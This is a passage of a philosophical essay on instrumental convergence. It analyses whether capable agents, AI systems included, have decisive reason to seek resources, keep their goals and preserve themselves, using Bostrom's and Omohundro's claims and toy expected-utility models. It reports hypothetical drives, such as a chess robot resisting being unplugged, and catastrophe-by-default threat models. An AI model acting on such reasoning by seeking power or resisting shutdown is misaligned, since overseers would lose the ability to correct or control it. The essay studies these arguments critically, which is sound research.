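# Whether capable agents have decisive reason to acquire resources and keep options open

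## Reasons, means and the claim that capable agents seek the same things

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same means, because money, time, knowledge and freedom of action help with almost anything. Most of the people who developed the thesis had artificial intelligence in mind. If it holds, one could predict that a very capable AI system would seek resources and power even without knowing the system's aims. The thesis draws on a general philosophical theory of how an end gives an agent reason to take a means, and of how such reasons compete with others. Almost any end seems to give an agent some reason to acquire resources and keep options open, but it is much less clear that this reason usually settles what the agent should do.

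The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Suppose the agent could stop on the way to earn extra money, or to collect a map and a sturdier bag. Each would help a little, since prices go up and bags tear, but each would also take time. Gallow concludes that hoarding resources would be irrational here because it only prolongs the wait. That seems right, but the extra money still seems to count for something. The agent has a reason to stop for it, which is outweighed by the reason to deliver the milk quickly.

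### Reasons and their weight

A *reason*, here, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action for an agent. For example, the fact that it is raining is a reason for Samantha to open her umbrella (Kauppinen, *Favoring*). A *final end* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as most parents want their children to be happy. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves one of the agent's ends. Someone who has decided to give up smoking, for instance, has a reason to stop buying cigarettes (Way, *Instrumental Rationality*).

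Reasons can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humour is a reason to tell it and the embarrassment is a reason not to. Both are *pro tanto* reasons, meaning each has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought to keep quiet, but the humour is still a reason to tell the joke.

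Cullity, in *Weighing Reasons*, follows Derek Parfit in calling the reasons for an action *sufficient* when no alternative has stronger support overall. A hungry person outside two equally good cafés has sufficient reason to enter either. Reasons for an action are *decisive* when it has stronger support than every alternative, so the agent ought to do it. Cullity's example is a new university teacher who feels like resigning to escape the stress but knows that the feeling will pass and that the job will suit them in the long run. Escaping the stress is a real reason to resign, but the reasons to stay defeat it.

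Some philosophers think this standard for "decisive" is too low. Cullity describes a free afternoon on which one could take a bike ride or lie in a hammock reading poetry. The ride would be more enjoyable, yet it sounds wrong to say that one *ought* to get out of the hammock. Perhaps one ought to do something only when the reasons for it are much stronger than the reasons for the alternatives. If so, it is harder to show that the reason to acquire resources is decisive.

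Cullity also warns against counting the same reason twice. If his wife goes into labour, that is a reason to drive her to the hospital. So is the fact that driving there is the most convenient way to make sure she gives birth somewhere safe. The two shouldn't be added together, because the first gets its weight from the second. Cullity calls the first reason derivative. The milk agent's reason to earn money is also derivative, because any weight it has comes from the milk.

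When outcomes are uncertain, writers on this topic usually compare actions by their *expected utility*, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome to the agent by its probability and adding up the results. A £2 raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £100 has an expected value of £1, so a person who cares only about the money should not buy it.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

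The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, which will resist being unplugged because it can't win games if it is unplugged. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) lists the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and says that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

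Omohundro also argued for treating advanced systems as maximisers of expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. Competitors can exploit such weaknesses, so a system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) is more cautious about the related case of incoherent beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that never bets, may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

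Bostrom gave the convergence thesis its name and its usual wording. Some instrumental values are convergent, he wrote, in the sense that attaining them would raise the chances of the agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five, and for most of them he also mentions circumstances that weaken the case:

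- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals. An agent that still has a goal tomorrow will still be working towards it. It might nevertheless change its goals to win the trust of a partner who can inspect them.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advice to hand may have little use for more intelligence of its own.
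- Technological perfection, or finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. Against this the agent has to set the cost of obtaining the technology, learning to use it and fitting it in with what it already has.
- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. Agents without a cheap way of gathering resources may often find the investment not worth making.

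Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower may or may not control. He observes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies, since failing to file causes trouble that interferes with many other goals. The comparison rightly treats the thesis as a claim about reasons, similar to the political philosopher John Rawls's earlier claim that people want "primary goods", such as income and liberty, whatever else they want.

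### Why the thesis needs a companion

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final end. A highly intelligent machine's only final end might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis therefore denies that intelligence brings good ends with it. If intelligence did bring good ends, one could predict a superintelligent agent's conduct from those ends and would have less cause to worry about its means.

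Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which makes the thesis much easier to accept. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he does not mind pains that will fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, Bostrom argues that there might be moral truths that move every fully rational agent, and that a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

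The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely or, as Bostrom notes, that it is easy to give a machine whatever goal one likes. Gallow points out that an agent trained for a particular task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have any of the countless other desires it might have had, though he sets this worry aside to examine the rest of the argument. Bostrom lists two ways of predicting an advanced agent's conduct from its ends. An observer might know what competent designers built it to want or, if the agent is a digital copy of a human mind, might know the human. Convergent means would offer a third way, available even to an observer who knows almost nothing about the agent's ends. This is why the convergence thesis matters in arguments about AI. According to Gallow, Bostrom suggested in 2014, with hedges,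 that the two theses together outline an argument for expecting catastrophe as the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

### From valuable to have to rational to pursue

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the word "implying", which links a claim about how certain things would benefit an agent that had them to a claim about what agents are likely to do. Gallow calls the claim about benefits the *convergent instrumental value thesis* and reserves *instrumental convergence thesis* for the claim that pursuing these things will likely be rational. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws much the same distinction, calling the two claims *Goal Realization* and *Goal Pursuit*. In plainer terms, the distinction is between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue.

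Omohundro (2013) takes the same step in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He reasons that more resources usually make better outcomes possible, and that a rational system will "therefore" develop subgoals of acquiring them.

Gallow thinks this is a bad inference and offers himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on the value of having it, but also on what the pursuit would require, the chance of success, how bad failure would be and what else the agent could be doing.

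Some invented numbers for the milk agent show how far apart the two halves can be. Suppose delivering the milk is worth 100 points, minus one for every minute of waiting, and a failed trip is worth nothing. The trip takes ten minutes, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the coins in the agent's pocket will cover the price. Going straight to the shop then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If a neighbour handed the agent a full wallet at the door, success would be certain and the expected utility would rise to 90, so having the extra money is worth 4.5 points. But the agent would have to earn the money, which takes fifty minutes. The milk would then arrive after an hour and be worth only 40. The agent should therefore go straight to the shop unless it can earn the money in less than four and a half minutes.

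If the agent instead has no money, going straight to the shop gets no milk and scores zero, while the detour still scores 40. The detour is clearly the better of the two plans, so the reason to earn money is decisive. The agent has the same end as before, and only its circumstances are different.

The milk agent has only one end, so the only drawback of pursuing a means to it is delay. Most agents we know have several ends, and a means to one can harm the others. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

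Bostrom does allow for drawbacks. He considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and argues that even this agent could go on acquiring resources without limit, using them to check and recheck its count, provided that doing so has no relevant drawback for the agent and no alternative action has a higher expected utility. Under those conditions, whatever is valuable to have is rational to pursue. The step from "valuable to have" to "rational to pursue" therefore needs an extra premise about drawbacks and alternatives. Bostrom gives grounds for thinking that this premise would come close to holding for a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with self-copying space probes that make distant resources very easy to acquire. For most agents in most situations, the premise would need a separate argument.

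The claim that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain some advantage is ambiguous, though people often conclude from it that the system will try. As Gallow notes, it could mean that the advantage would be good for the system to have or that pursuing it would be rational, and the first is much easier to show than the second. Thorstad finds that several later writers define instrumental convergence as only the first kind of claim, about value. He also distinguishes an even stronger thesis, that agents would pursue power to a degree catastrophic for humanity.

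### Convergent and decisive

Counting how many different ends a means would serve shows whether the means is convergent. Finding out whether a particular agent has decisive reason to adopt it requires a different test, which is to weigh the agent's reasons for each of its options.

A resource can be useful for many ends without an agent having decisive reason to acquire it, and the reverse is also possible. Extra money serves a very wide range of ends, but the milk agent, which already has coins in its pocket, ought not to stop and earn more. A person who most wants to hear a particular pianist's farewell concert may have decisive reason to buy a ticket, although it would serve hardly any other end.

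The number of different ends a means would serve does not add to the weight of one agent's reason to pursue it. The milk agent's reason to earn money gets all its weight from the milk, so the fact that sand-counters and chess robots would like money too gives it no further reason to earn any. An agent that does not know what it will want next year is in a different position, because some of those possible ends may turn out to be its own. Convergence does give evidence to an onlooker, who can guess that an agent has *some* reason to acquire resources without knowing what it wants. The onlooker has to find out in another way how strong that reason is and what stands against it.

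### Four questions

The claim that capable agents will seek resources and power therefore conflates four questions, and answering one does not settle the next.

1. Is there a reason to acquire? Usually there is, but not always. Gallow mentions an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence and which has the chance to do so at once. Such an agent has no instrumental reason to preserve itself.

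2. How much does the reason weigh? Extra money was worth 4.5 points to the milk agent with coins in its pocket, and far more to the one without. Opposing reasons vary in weight as well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother and would find it more restful to stay at home; if she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs the rest.

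3. Does the reason prevail? Having an end is not enough to make it so. If it would be wicked or crazy to take the means to an end, Way writes, then one ought not to take them.

4. Will the agent act on it? Even a decisive reason moves only an agent that responds to it.

A small difference between Gallow and Thorstad illustrates the gap between the third question and the fourth. Gallow's second half is about what it would be *rational* for an agent to pursue, while Thorstad's is about what agents are likely to pursue *in fact*. Getting from the first to the second requires assuming that agents do what they have most reason to do. Bostrom offers some support for this, arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons. But Thorstad points out that many arguments in this area assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, roughly as expected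 utility maximisers would, and that this may not be obvious. An agent might have decisive reason to gather tools and never notice, or it might have no such reason and still gather them on every errand out of a habit left over from training. From the outside, the second agent would look the same as one that had worked out what the tools were for.

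## When an end gives a reason to take a means

Someone who wants to stay dry in the rain has a reason to put up an umbrella. If the umbrella is full of holes, or the person would rather get wet, the reason disappears. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, uses this example to introduce a principle that almost all philosophers accept: an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it *promotes* one of the agent's ends. The principle leaves open what promotion is. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence depends on the answer, and he reconstructs the case as follows:

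1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. Almost whatever the agent's goals are, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever its goals are, a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

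The conclusion follows from the premises, and Sharadin accepts premise 1. He also accepts that the conclusion would be bad, since an agent that acted on such a reason might leave people without resources they need. But he challenges premise 2. If the conclusion is true, perhaps nobody should build very capable AI systems, so he thinks the premise needs more support than an intuition about what promotes what. The premise can seem obvious because energy, for example, is useful for almost anything, and an agent could sell any energy it didn't need and buy something else.

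The argument concerns only whether there is a reason, and Sharadin suspects that any such reason would usually be very weak. So even a sound version would not settle whether the reason is decisive.

### More likely than what?

The simplest idea is that an act promotes an end by making it more likely. Opening a working umbrella in the rain raises the probability of staying dry. But "more likely" needs a baseline, something to compare the act with, and philosophers have had surprising trouble finding the right one. Sharadin discusses three proposals:

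- *Compared with doing nothing.* Artie has applied for a job and will get it unless he does something further, such as asking how the application is going. Doing nothing is then the only way for Artie to serve his end. But doing nothing can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does, so on this proposal it doesn't promote his end.
- *Compared with not doing the act.* Behrends and DiPaolo, in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, imagine Debbie sitting in front of three buttons. Buttons A and B are each certain to give her what she wants, and button C is certain not to. Suppose she presses A but would otherwise have pressed B. She would have got what she wanted either way, so on this proposal pressing A did not promote her desire, although it guaranteed success.
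- *Compared with the moment before the act.* Artie now has the job and wants tenure. His chance is 95 per cent if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes sporadically and 0.1 per cent if he never publishes. He is conscientious, so the probabilities that he will choose these plans are 88, 10 and 2 per cent. Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75 per cent, so on this proposal it works against his end. That seems absurd, given how much better it is than publishing nothing.

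Sharadin's remedy, which he developed earlier with Dellsén, is to build the comparison into promotion itself. An act never promotes an end on its own, only *rather than* some other act. Doing A rather than B promotes goal G if and only if

Pr(G | A) > Pr(G | B),

where Pr(G | A) is the probability of achieving G given that the agent does A. Debbie promotes her desire by pressing A rather than C, but not by pressing A rather than B. Artie promotes his tenure by publishing sporadically rather than never, but not by publishing sporadically rather than regularly. If promotion works like this, instrumental reasons do too. They are always reasons to do one thing rather than another.

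### Extreme resources rather than what?

Sharadin shows why this matters with the example of Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, so he has a reason to eat people rather than poison. This is worrying only if Brett is likely to face just those two options, but the claim sounds terrifying without the words "rather than poison".

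Sharadin thinks premise 2 leaves out the same kind of words. If the missing words are "rather than no resources at all", the premise is plausible for almost any end, but the resulting reason is dangerous only when an agent has to choose between everything and nothing. On this reading, Sharadin remarks, one could make superintelligent agents safe by guaranteeing them a basic income, which can't be what Bostrom had in mind. If the missing words are instead "rather than moderate levels of resources", the resulting reason would be dangerous in many situations, but the premise is false for many ends. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class has to avoid becoming extremely rich.

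Most agents have more than two options, so acquiring extreme resources must be compared with all the others. If it serves the agent's end better than every alternative, the agent has most instrumental reason to do it. If it is better only than acquiring nothing, the agent will do something else. Sharadin is right that showing it is better than acquiring nothing does little to show it is the best option.

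However, this point does not depend on his account of promotion. On a looser account, an act would promote an end if it was better for that end than at least one alternative. Premise 2 would then be true of almost any end, but only in the sense in which Brett has a reason to eat people, and nobody could predict much from a reason that is so easy to have. On either account, the worrying claim is that trying to acquire a vast amount serves most ends better than trying to acquire a moderate amount.

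The gum example makes that claim look weaker than it is. A million dollars would slightly improve the person's chances of getting the gum, since the shop might have raised its prices or another customer might want the last packet. Bostrom's example of a paperclip maker that keeps acquiring resources to recheck its count relies on tiny gains of this sort. The main reason not to get a million dollars first is that the person wants the gum now, and the shop will have shut long before the money arrives.

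Like Gallow, Sharadin separates having resources from pursuing them. He does so in discussing open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, where an agent could always use more resources to find more digits. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most of a superintelligent agent's goals would be open-ended. He also points out that even if having extreme resources is better for such a goal than having moderate ones, *pursuing* extreme resources may not be, because the pursuit is usually harder and can fail in ways that leave the agent worse off than a modest attempt would. This is a good reason not to assume that pursuing extreme resources is better for such goals, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. How hard and risky the pursuit is varies from agent to agent, and no definition of promotion can settle that.

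### Promotion as fit

Sharadin also considers a *fit-based* account of promotion, which he helped develop in earlier work and which doesn't rely on probability. A goal represents the world as being a certain way, and the world can match it more or less closely. If Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99 per cent of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. On this account, an act promotes a goal if the world in which the agent does it fits the goal better than the world did before.

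This account is attractive partly because people can apparently make progress towards impossible goals. Someone whose goal is to achieve nothing cannot succeed, because success would be an achievement. But they can get closer by wrecking their other projects, even though their probability of success stays at zero.

Sharadin argues that if promotion is a matter of fit, premise 2 is false. A millionaire who gains one more dollar does not make the world any more like one in which he has a stick of gum. More generally, acquiring extreme resources improves the fit only if the goal itself involves having them.

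This argument seems to prove too much. It also implies that buying a train ticket to Edinburgh doesn't promote the goal of being in Edinburgh, since the buyer is still at home. An account of means that excludes ordinary preparations is incomplete. One could instead compare entire courses of events, including what buying the ticket leads to, but then money that eventually pays for something the agent wants would also improve the fit. Sharadin notes that defenders of the fit-based account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, to allow for acts that only make success more likely. The combined account again needs a baseline, so the fit-based account adds little to his case against premise 2.

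### An outweighed reason or no reason at all?

Acquiring a resource can help an end in one way and harm it in another. The milk agent with coins in its pocket could stop for fifty minutes to earn extra money, which would make the purchase certain but delay the milk considerably. Stopping would be worse overall for the only end the agent has, so perhaps that end gives it no reason to stop at all, though it is natural to say that the agent has a reason to stop and that the delay outweighs it.

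The answer depends partly on exactly what the end is. Stopping to earn money raises the probability of success from 95 to 100 per cent if the agent wants the milk delivered at some point today, but makes success impossible if it wants the milk within twenty minutes. The agent in the example wants the milk as soon as possible, so both effects matter to the same end. Going straight to the shop has an expected utility of 85.5, stopping to earn money has 40, and staying at home has zero. If we apply Sharadin's account to expected utility instead of probability, the agent has a reason to stop rather than stay at home, but no reason to stop rather than go straight to the shop.

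Niko Kolodny and John Brunero (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, describe a case in which someone seems to have "no reason at all" to take a means to an end. A doctor is certain to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve the patient's pain. If the doctor also gave Drug 2, it would first neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to make a third drug, which would relieve the pain instead. Drug 2 would be part of the cause of the relief, but the patient would get the relief without it. However small the drawbacks of giving Drug 2, the doctor still shouldn't give it. This suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, rather than a reason that the drawbacks outweigh.

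The same test gives a different result for the milk agent, which ought to stop if earning the money takes less than four and a half minutes. Since the agent ought to stop when the stop is short enough, it seems to have a reason to stop after all. But if the coins were certain to cover the price, even a one-second stop would waste time, and the agent would have no reason to make it.

Someone might object that a four-minute stop and a fifty-minute stop are different acts, and that only one of them promotes the end. Kolodny and Brunero repeat Ryan Millsap's example of Kenny, who needs to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display. Baking a giant loaf is a way of baking a loaf, but it would use all the flour, so presumably Kenny has no reason to do it. Perhaps the fifty-minute stop is a milder case of this.

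The account of reasons in *Reasons as Premises of Good Reasoning* (Way 2017) offers a response. Way argues that a fact is a reason for an act if one could reason well from the fact to the act, and that good reasoning can be *defeasible*, meaning that further information can defeat it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch can reason well from the promise to keeping it. They can no longer do so if they learn that breaking the promise would save a life, but the promise is still a reason to keep it. Similarly, the milk agent could reason well from "the price may have gone up" to "I should get more money" until it learned how long getting the money would take.

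This makes it more plausible that the milk agent has an outweighed reason. It also affects how to understand the claim that almost any agent has *some* reason to acquire resources. The claim is easy to defend if outweighed reasons count, but then little follows from it about what an agent ought to do. If only the overall effect on the end counts, the claim is false in many ordinary situations, including the milk agent's.

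### What rationality strictly requires

Reasons of this kind only favour a means, but instrumental rationality also includes a stricter demand for consistency. According to Kolodny and Brunero, philosophers largely agree that an agent violates some requirement if it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means.

Each part of this formula matters. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may believe that doing so will cause pain. She needn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. But she must intend to use her instruments. A student who has just started a doctorate needn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork, since there will be time to form that intention later. Raz concludes from such cases that people may have very few opportunities to violate the requirement.

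The requirement applies only to *necessary* means, those without which the agent will not achieve the end. A *sufficient* means guarantees the end, but other means may guarantee it too. Flying is a sufficient means of getting to Alaska, but someone who intends to go there and refuses to fly is consistent if they plan to go by ship. Many means are neither necessary nor sufficient but are *helpful*, meaning that they make the end easier or more likely, as the map and the sturdier bag do for the milk agent.

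General resources are usually helpful for an end rather than necessary for it. An agent with no money does need some to buy milk, but it may be able to borrow the money instead of earning it. An agent that already has enough money doesn't need more, though more might help. Resources such as money and energy are useful for so many ends partly because they can substitute for one another, and a resource that has a substitute is not necessary.

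Maximising ends are an exception. If an agent intends to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, anything that would lead to more digits overall is necessary for achieving that end. If it intends to calculate a million digits, it can stop acquiring computers once it has enough. So the strict requirement can support unlimited acquisition, but only when an agent has a maximising end and acquiring more would in fact further it.

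In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum defends a broader requirement, that someone who is baking a cake has to pursue sufficient means of doing so. This doesn't mean pursuing every means that would help. Raz holds that when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help us do it, "but only one". On this principle, an agent that can get the milk by going straight to the shop has no further reason to follow a second plan that begins with earning money.

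### Dropping the end

A person can also avoid violating the requirement by giving up the end. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On a *narrow-scope* reading, the requirement tells him to intend the killing. If rational requirements are also claims about what people ought to do, then he ought to intend it, which is hard to believe. John Broome and others therefore prefer a *wide-scope* reading, on which the ruler can meet the requirement by intending the killing, by giving up his belief that it is necessary or by giving up his intention to stay in power. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) defends a reading of this kind against the worry that people could give themselves reasons for a means simply by forming an intention, however they came to form it.

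On the wide-scope reading, an agent that finds a means too burdensome can consistently drop the end, so the requirement alone doesn't give it a reason to take the means. Raz argues in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that having a goal doesn't provide such a reason either. A murderer can't create a reason to poison someone merely by adopting the goal of killing that person. Raz thinks the reason to take a means comes from a reason to pursue the end. If he is right, an agent that wants to count grains of sand has no reason to collect buckets unless it has a reason to count the grains. On a desire-based view, wanting to count them is enough to give the agent a reason to collect buckets.

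Kolodny has suggested elsewhere that the requirement may have no authority of its own. When we tell someone that rationality requires them to take a means, he argues, we are pointing out what they already believe they have reason to do, and that belief may be false. This helps explain why the convergence thesis could still be useful for prediction if Raz is right about reasons. A sand-counting agent that wrongly believes it has good reason to count sand will probably also believe it has reason to get a bucket. But the prediction that it will get one depends on the agent's beliefs and on its continuing to pursue its end.

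### The timing problem

Bostrom expects capable agents to keep their ends, which he calls goal-content integrity and lists among his convergent means. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies on means-rationality alone, because its defenders want it to hold for agents with almost any ends. But they argue that an agent that abandons an end no longer has it, so the agent does not fail to take a required means to any end it has.

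In one version of the argument, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half painted. It seems that she was never means-irrational, because on the first day she was working towards her goal and on the second she no longer had it.

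In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the critic who put the example in this form replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that keeping the goal was necessary for it. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack a means one needs, but they make an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails, the agent no longer has the goal. The critic answers that means-irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not one later fails to achieve a goal one still has. The critic seems right. Someone who intends to fly abroad tomorrow but refuses to pack a passport is inconsistent today, even if the airline later cancels the flight.

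On the wide-scope reading, each side is partly right. Marian satisfies the requirement if she gives up her goal immediately. But if she still intends the wall to be blue, knows that this requires her to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it, she violates the requirement that same day. An agent can therefore consistently abandon an end, but can't consistently keep it while knowingly failing to intend the necessary means.

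Another objection starts from the way AI researchers often model goals, as a function that scores outcomes. For example, an agent might make ten paperclips a day, have two days left, and be able to switch its goal to making cakes on the first day. It judges both options by its current goal. Keeping that goal yields twenty paperclips and switching yields ten, so the agent will keep it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the general argument that an agent fixated on maximising such a function, and able to foresee the effects of its actions, would never choose to alter it.

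Southan responds that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still regard failures as irrelevant once it no longer had that goal. It is hard to see why an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would think this way, since losing interest in paperclips does not produce any. An agent might instead care about satisfying whatever goals it has at the time, but one participant in the discussion points out that an agent trying to maximise this satisfaction would want to give itself very easy goals. Southan denies that the argument assumes such an agent.

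Another reply draws on Tenenbaum's idea, discussed in Andreou (2023), that someone may be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment within it. For instance, someone who intends to write a book might put it off every day, each time with a good excuse, and never write it. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational over the two days even if she isn't irrational on either one.

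The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually instrumentally rational. Southan denies only that instrumental rationality requires this. An agent can therefore have a reason to keep its present ends without being irrational if it gives them up.

This affects how long an agent has reason to keep its means. When Marian stops caring about the wall, it no longer gives her a reason to keep the blue paint. Even before an agent gives up an end, it has less reason to prepare if it expects not to follow through. Kolodny and Brunero borrow an example in which two professors are each invited to review a book. Both must accept in order to write the review, but Professor Dispatch will probably write it and Professor Procrastinate almost certainly won't. Procrastinate seems to have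 less reason to accept, and perhaps he ought to decline. Similarly, the 2020 paper *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* describes necessary but insufficient means as pointless unless one actually intends to pursue the end.

So anyone who predicts that an agent will keep accumulating resources for years has to assume either that it will keep its present ends or that the resources will suit any new ones. Money might be useful for whatever Marian wants next, but blue paint probably won't be.

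## What can outweigh the reason to acquire

Suppose an agent's goal won't change, and more resources would certainly help achieve it. The agent still has to decide how long to spend acquiring them, because it can't work on the goal during that time.

### Acquire or proceed

An agent has H hours and wants to make as many units of something as it can. By hand it makes one unit an hour. Each hour it spends acquiring tools raises its rate by a fraction k for all the hours that remain. If it acquires tools for a hours and then works, it will make

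(1 + ka)(H − a)

units. The first bracket is its rate of work and the second is the number of hours left for working. Output is greatest when a = (H − 1/k)/2, or when a = 0 if H is below 1/k.

Let k be 0.1, so that ten hours of acquiring double the agent's rate. The best plan then depends on how long the agent has:

| Hours available | Best time to spend on tools | Units made with that plan | Units made by hand |
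|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 1 | 12.1 | 12 |
| 40 | 15 | 62.5 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 495 | 25,502.5 | 1,000 |

The agent always gives up one unit in its first hour of acquiring, the unit it would otherwise have made. In return, it makes an extra tenth of a unit in every remaining hour. With 8 hours available, that adds up to 0.7 of a unit, less than it gave up. With 40 hours, it adds up to 3.9 units. Each further hour of acquiring loses the agent more, because it could now be working faster, and gains it less, because less time remains. After spending 15 of the 40 hours acquiring, it would give up 2.5 units in the next hour to gain 2.4.

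The tools are equally useful in every row of the table, since each hour spent acquiring them adds a tenth of a unit to the hourly rate. Yet an agent with 8 hours should ignore them, while an agent with 40 hours should spend more than a third of its time acquiring them. So a resource's usefulness doesn't by itself determine whether the reason to acquire it is decisive.

The calculation also supports Sharadin's suspicion of arguments that move from some resources to extreme amounts. If the agent has 40 hours and spends 30 of them on tools, it ends up with 40 units, the same as it would have made by hand. If it spends 35 hours on tools, it ends up with 22.5. The agent has decisive reason to acquire a moderate amount, but acquiring a great deal would be worse than acquiring nothing. But the last row of the table shows how strong the reason becomes when an agent has a long time to use what it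 acquires.

### Risk, limits and discounting

The agent's attempt to acquire tools might also fail. Suppose the tools have an even chance of working, and the agent won't find out whether they do until it has finished acquiring them. With 40 hours, its best plan is now to spend 10 hours on tools, for an expected output of 45 units. If the chance is one in four or lower, it should spend all 40 hours working by hand.

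An agent that tries to acquire resources and fails sometimes loses more than time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers an agent that has to risk a bad outcome for the chance of reaching a more powerful position. Tarsney proves that if the new position would widen what the agent can bring about in every direction, any expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will take a small enough risk. How small depends on what the agent stands to gain. Suppose that going after the tools carries some chance of losing everything, including what the agent would have made by hand. An agent with 40 hours should accept any chance below 36 per cent, since 64 per cent of 62.5 is 40. An agent with 12 hours stands to gain only a tenth of a unit, so it should refuse even a 1 per cent chance.

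Diminishing returns also limit acquisition. If only the first five hours of acquiring improve the agent's rate, then an agent with 40 hours should stop acquiring after five and spend the other 35 on production, making 52.5 units. The agent still has decisive reason to acquire the first few tools, but no reason to acquire more.

An agent may also *discount* the future, valuing a benefit less the later it comes. Suppose each hour's output matters 10 per cent less to the agent than the previous hour's. Working by hand for all 40 hours is then worth as much as about 9.9 units made in the first hour, while spending 15 hours on tools is worth only about 4.8. This agent shouldn't spend even one hour on tools. If it discounted by 1 per cent an hour instead, the 15 hours would still be well spent.

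Bostrom mentions a very high discount rate as one reason why even a superintelligence with no rivals might decide not to develop a technology. But he argues that discounting alone would not end an agent's expansion through space, because the agent would discount the resources that future expansion uses as well as those it gains. If the agent is considering whether to launch one more probe in 100 million years, it discounts both what the launch will use and what the probe will gain, so the comparison between them stays roughly the same. Bostrom thinks this holds even though an exponential discount eventually shrinks the value of future resources faster than the agent's resources can grow. Because nothing travels faster than light, they can grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the time elapsed.

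This reply deals with the date of the launch, but the agent also has to wait for a probe to bring any benefit. If it discounts by 1 per cent a year and waits a century, the benefit has to be worth about 2.7 times the resources used. If it waits a thousand years, the figure is more than 20,000 times. So discounting can make distant resources not worth pursuing, even though it sets no date after which nearby ones stop being worthwhile. Rivals can have a similar effect, since, as Bostrom points out, an agent that starts late may find everything within reach already secured by others.

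### Ends that an agent can finish

Suppose the agent wants 30 units by the end of its 40 hours, rather than as many as possible. It can make them by hand with ten hours to spare, so it doesn't need any tools.

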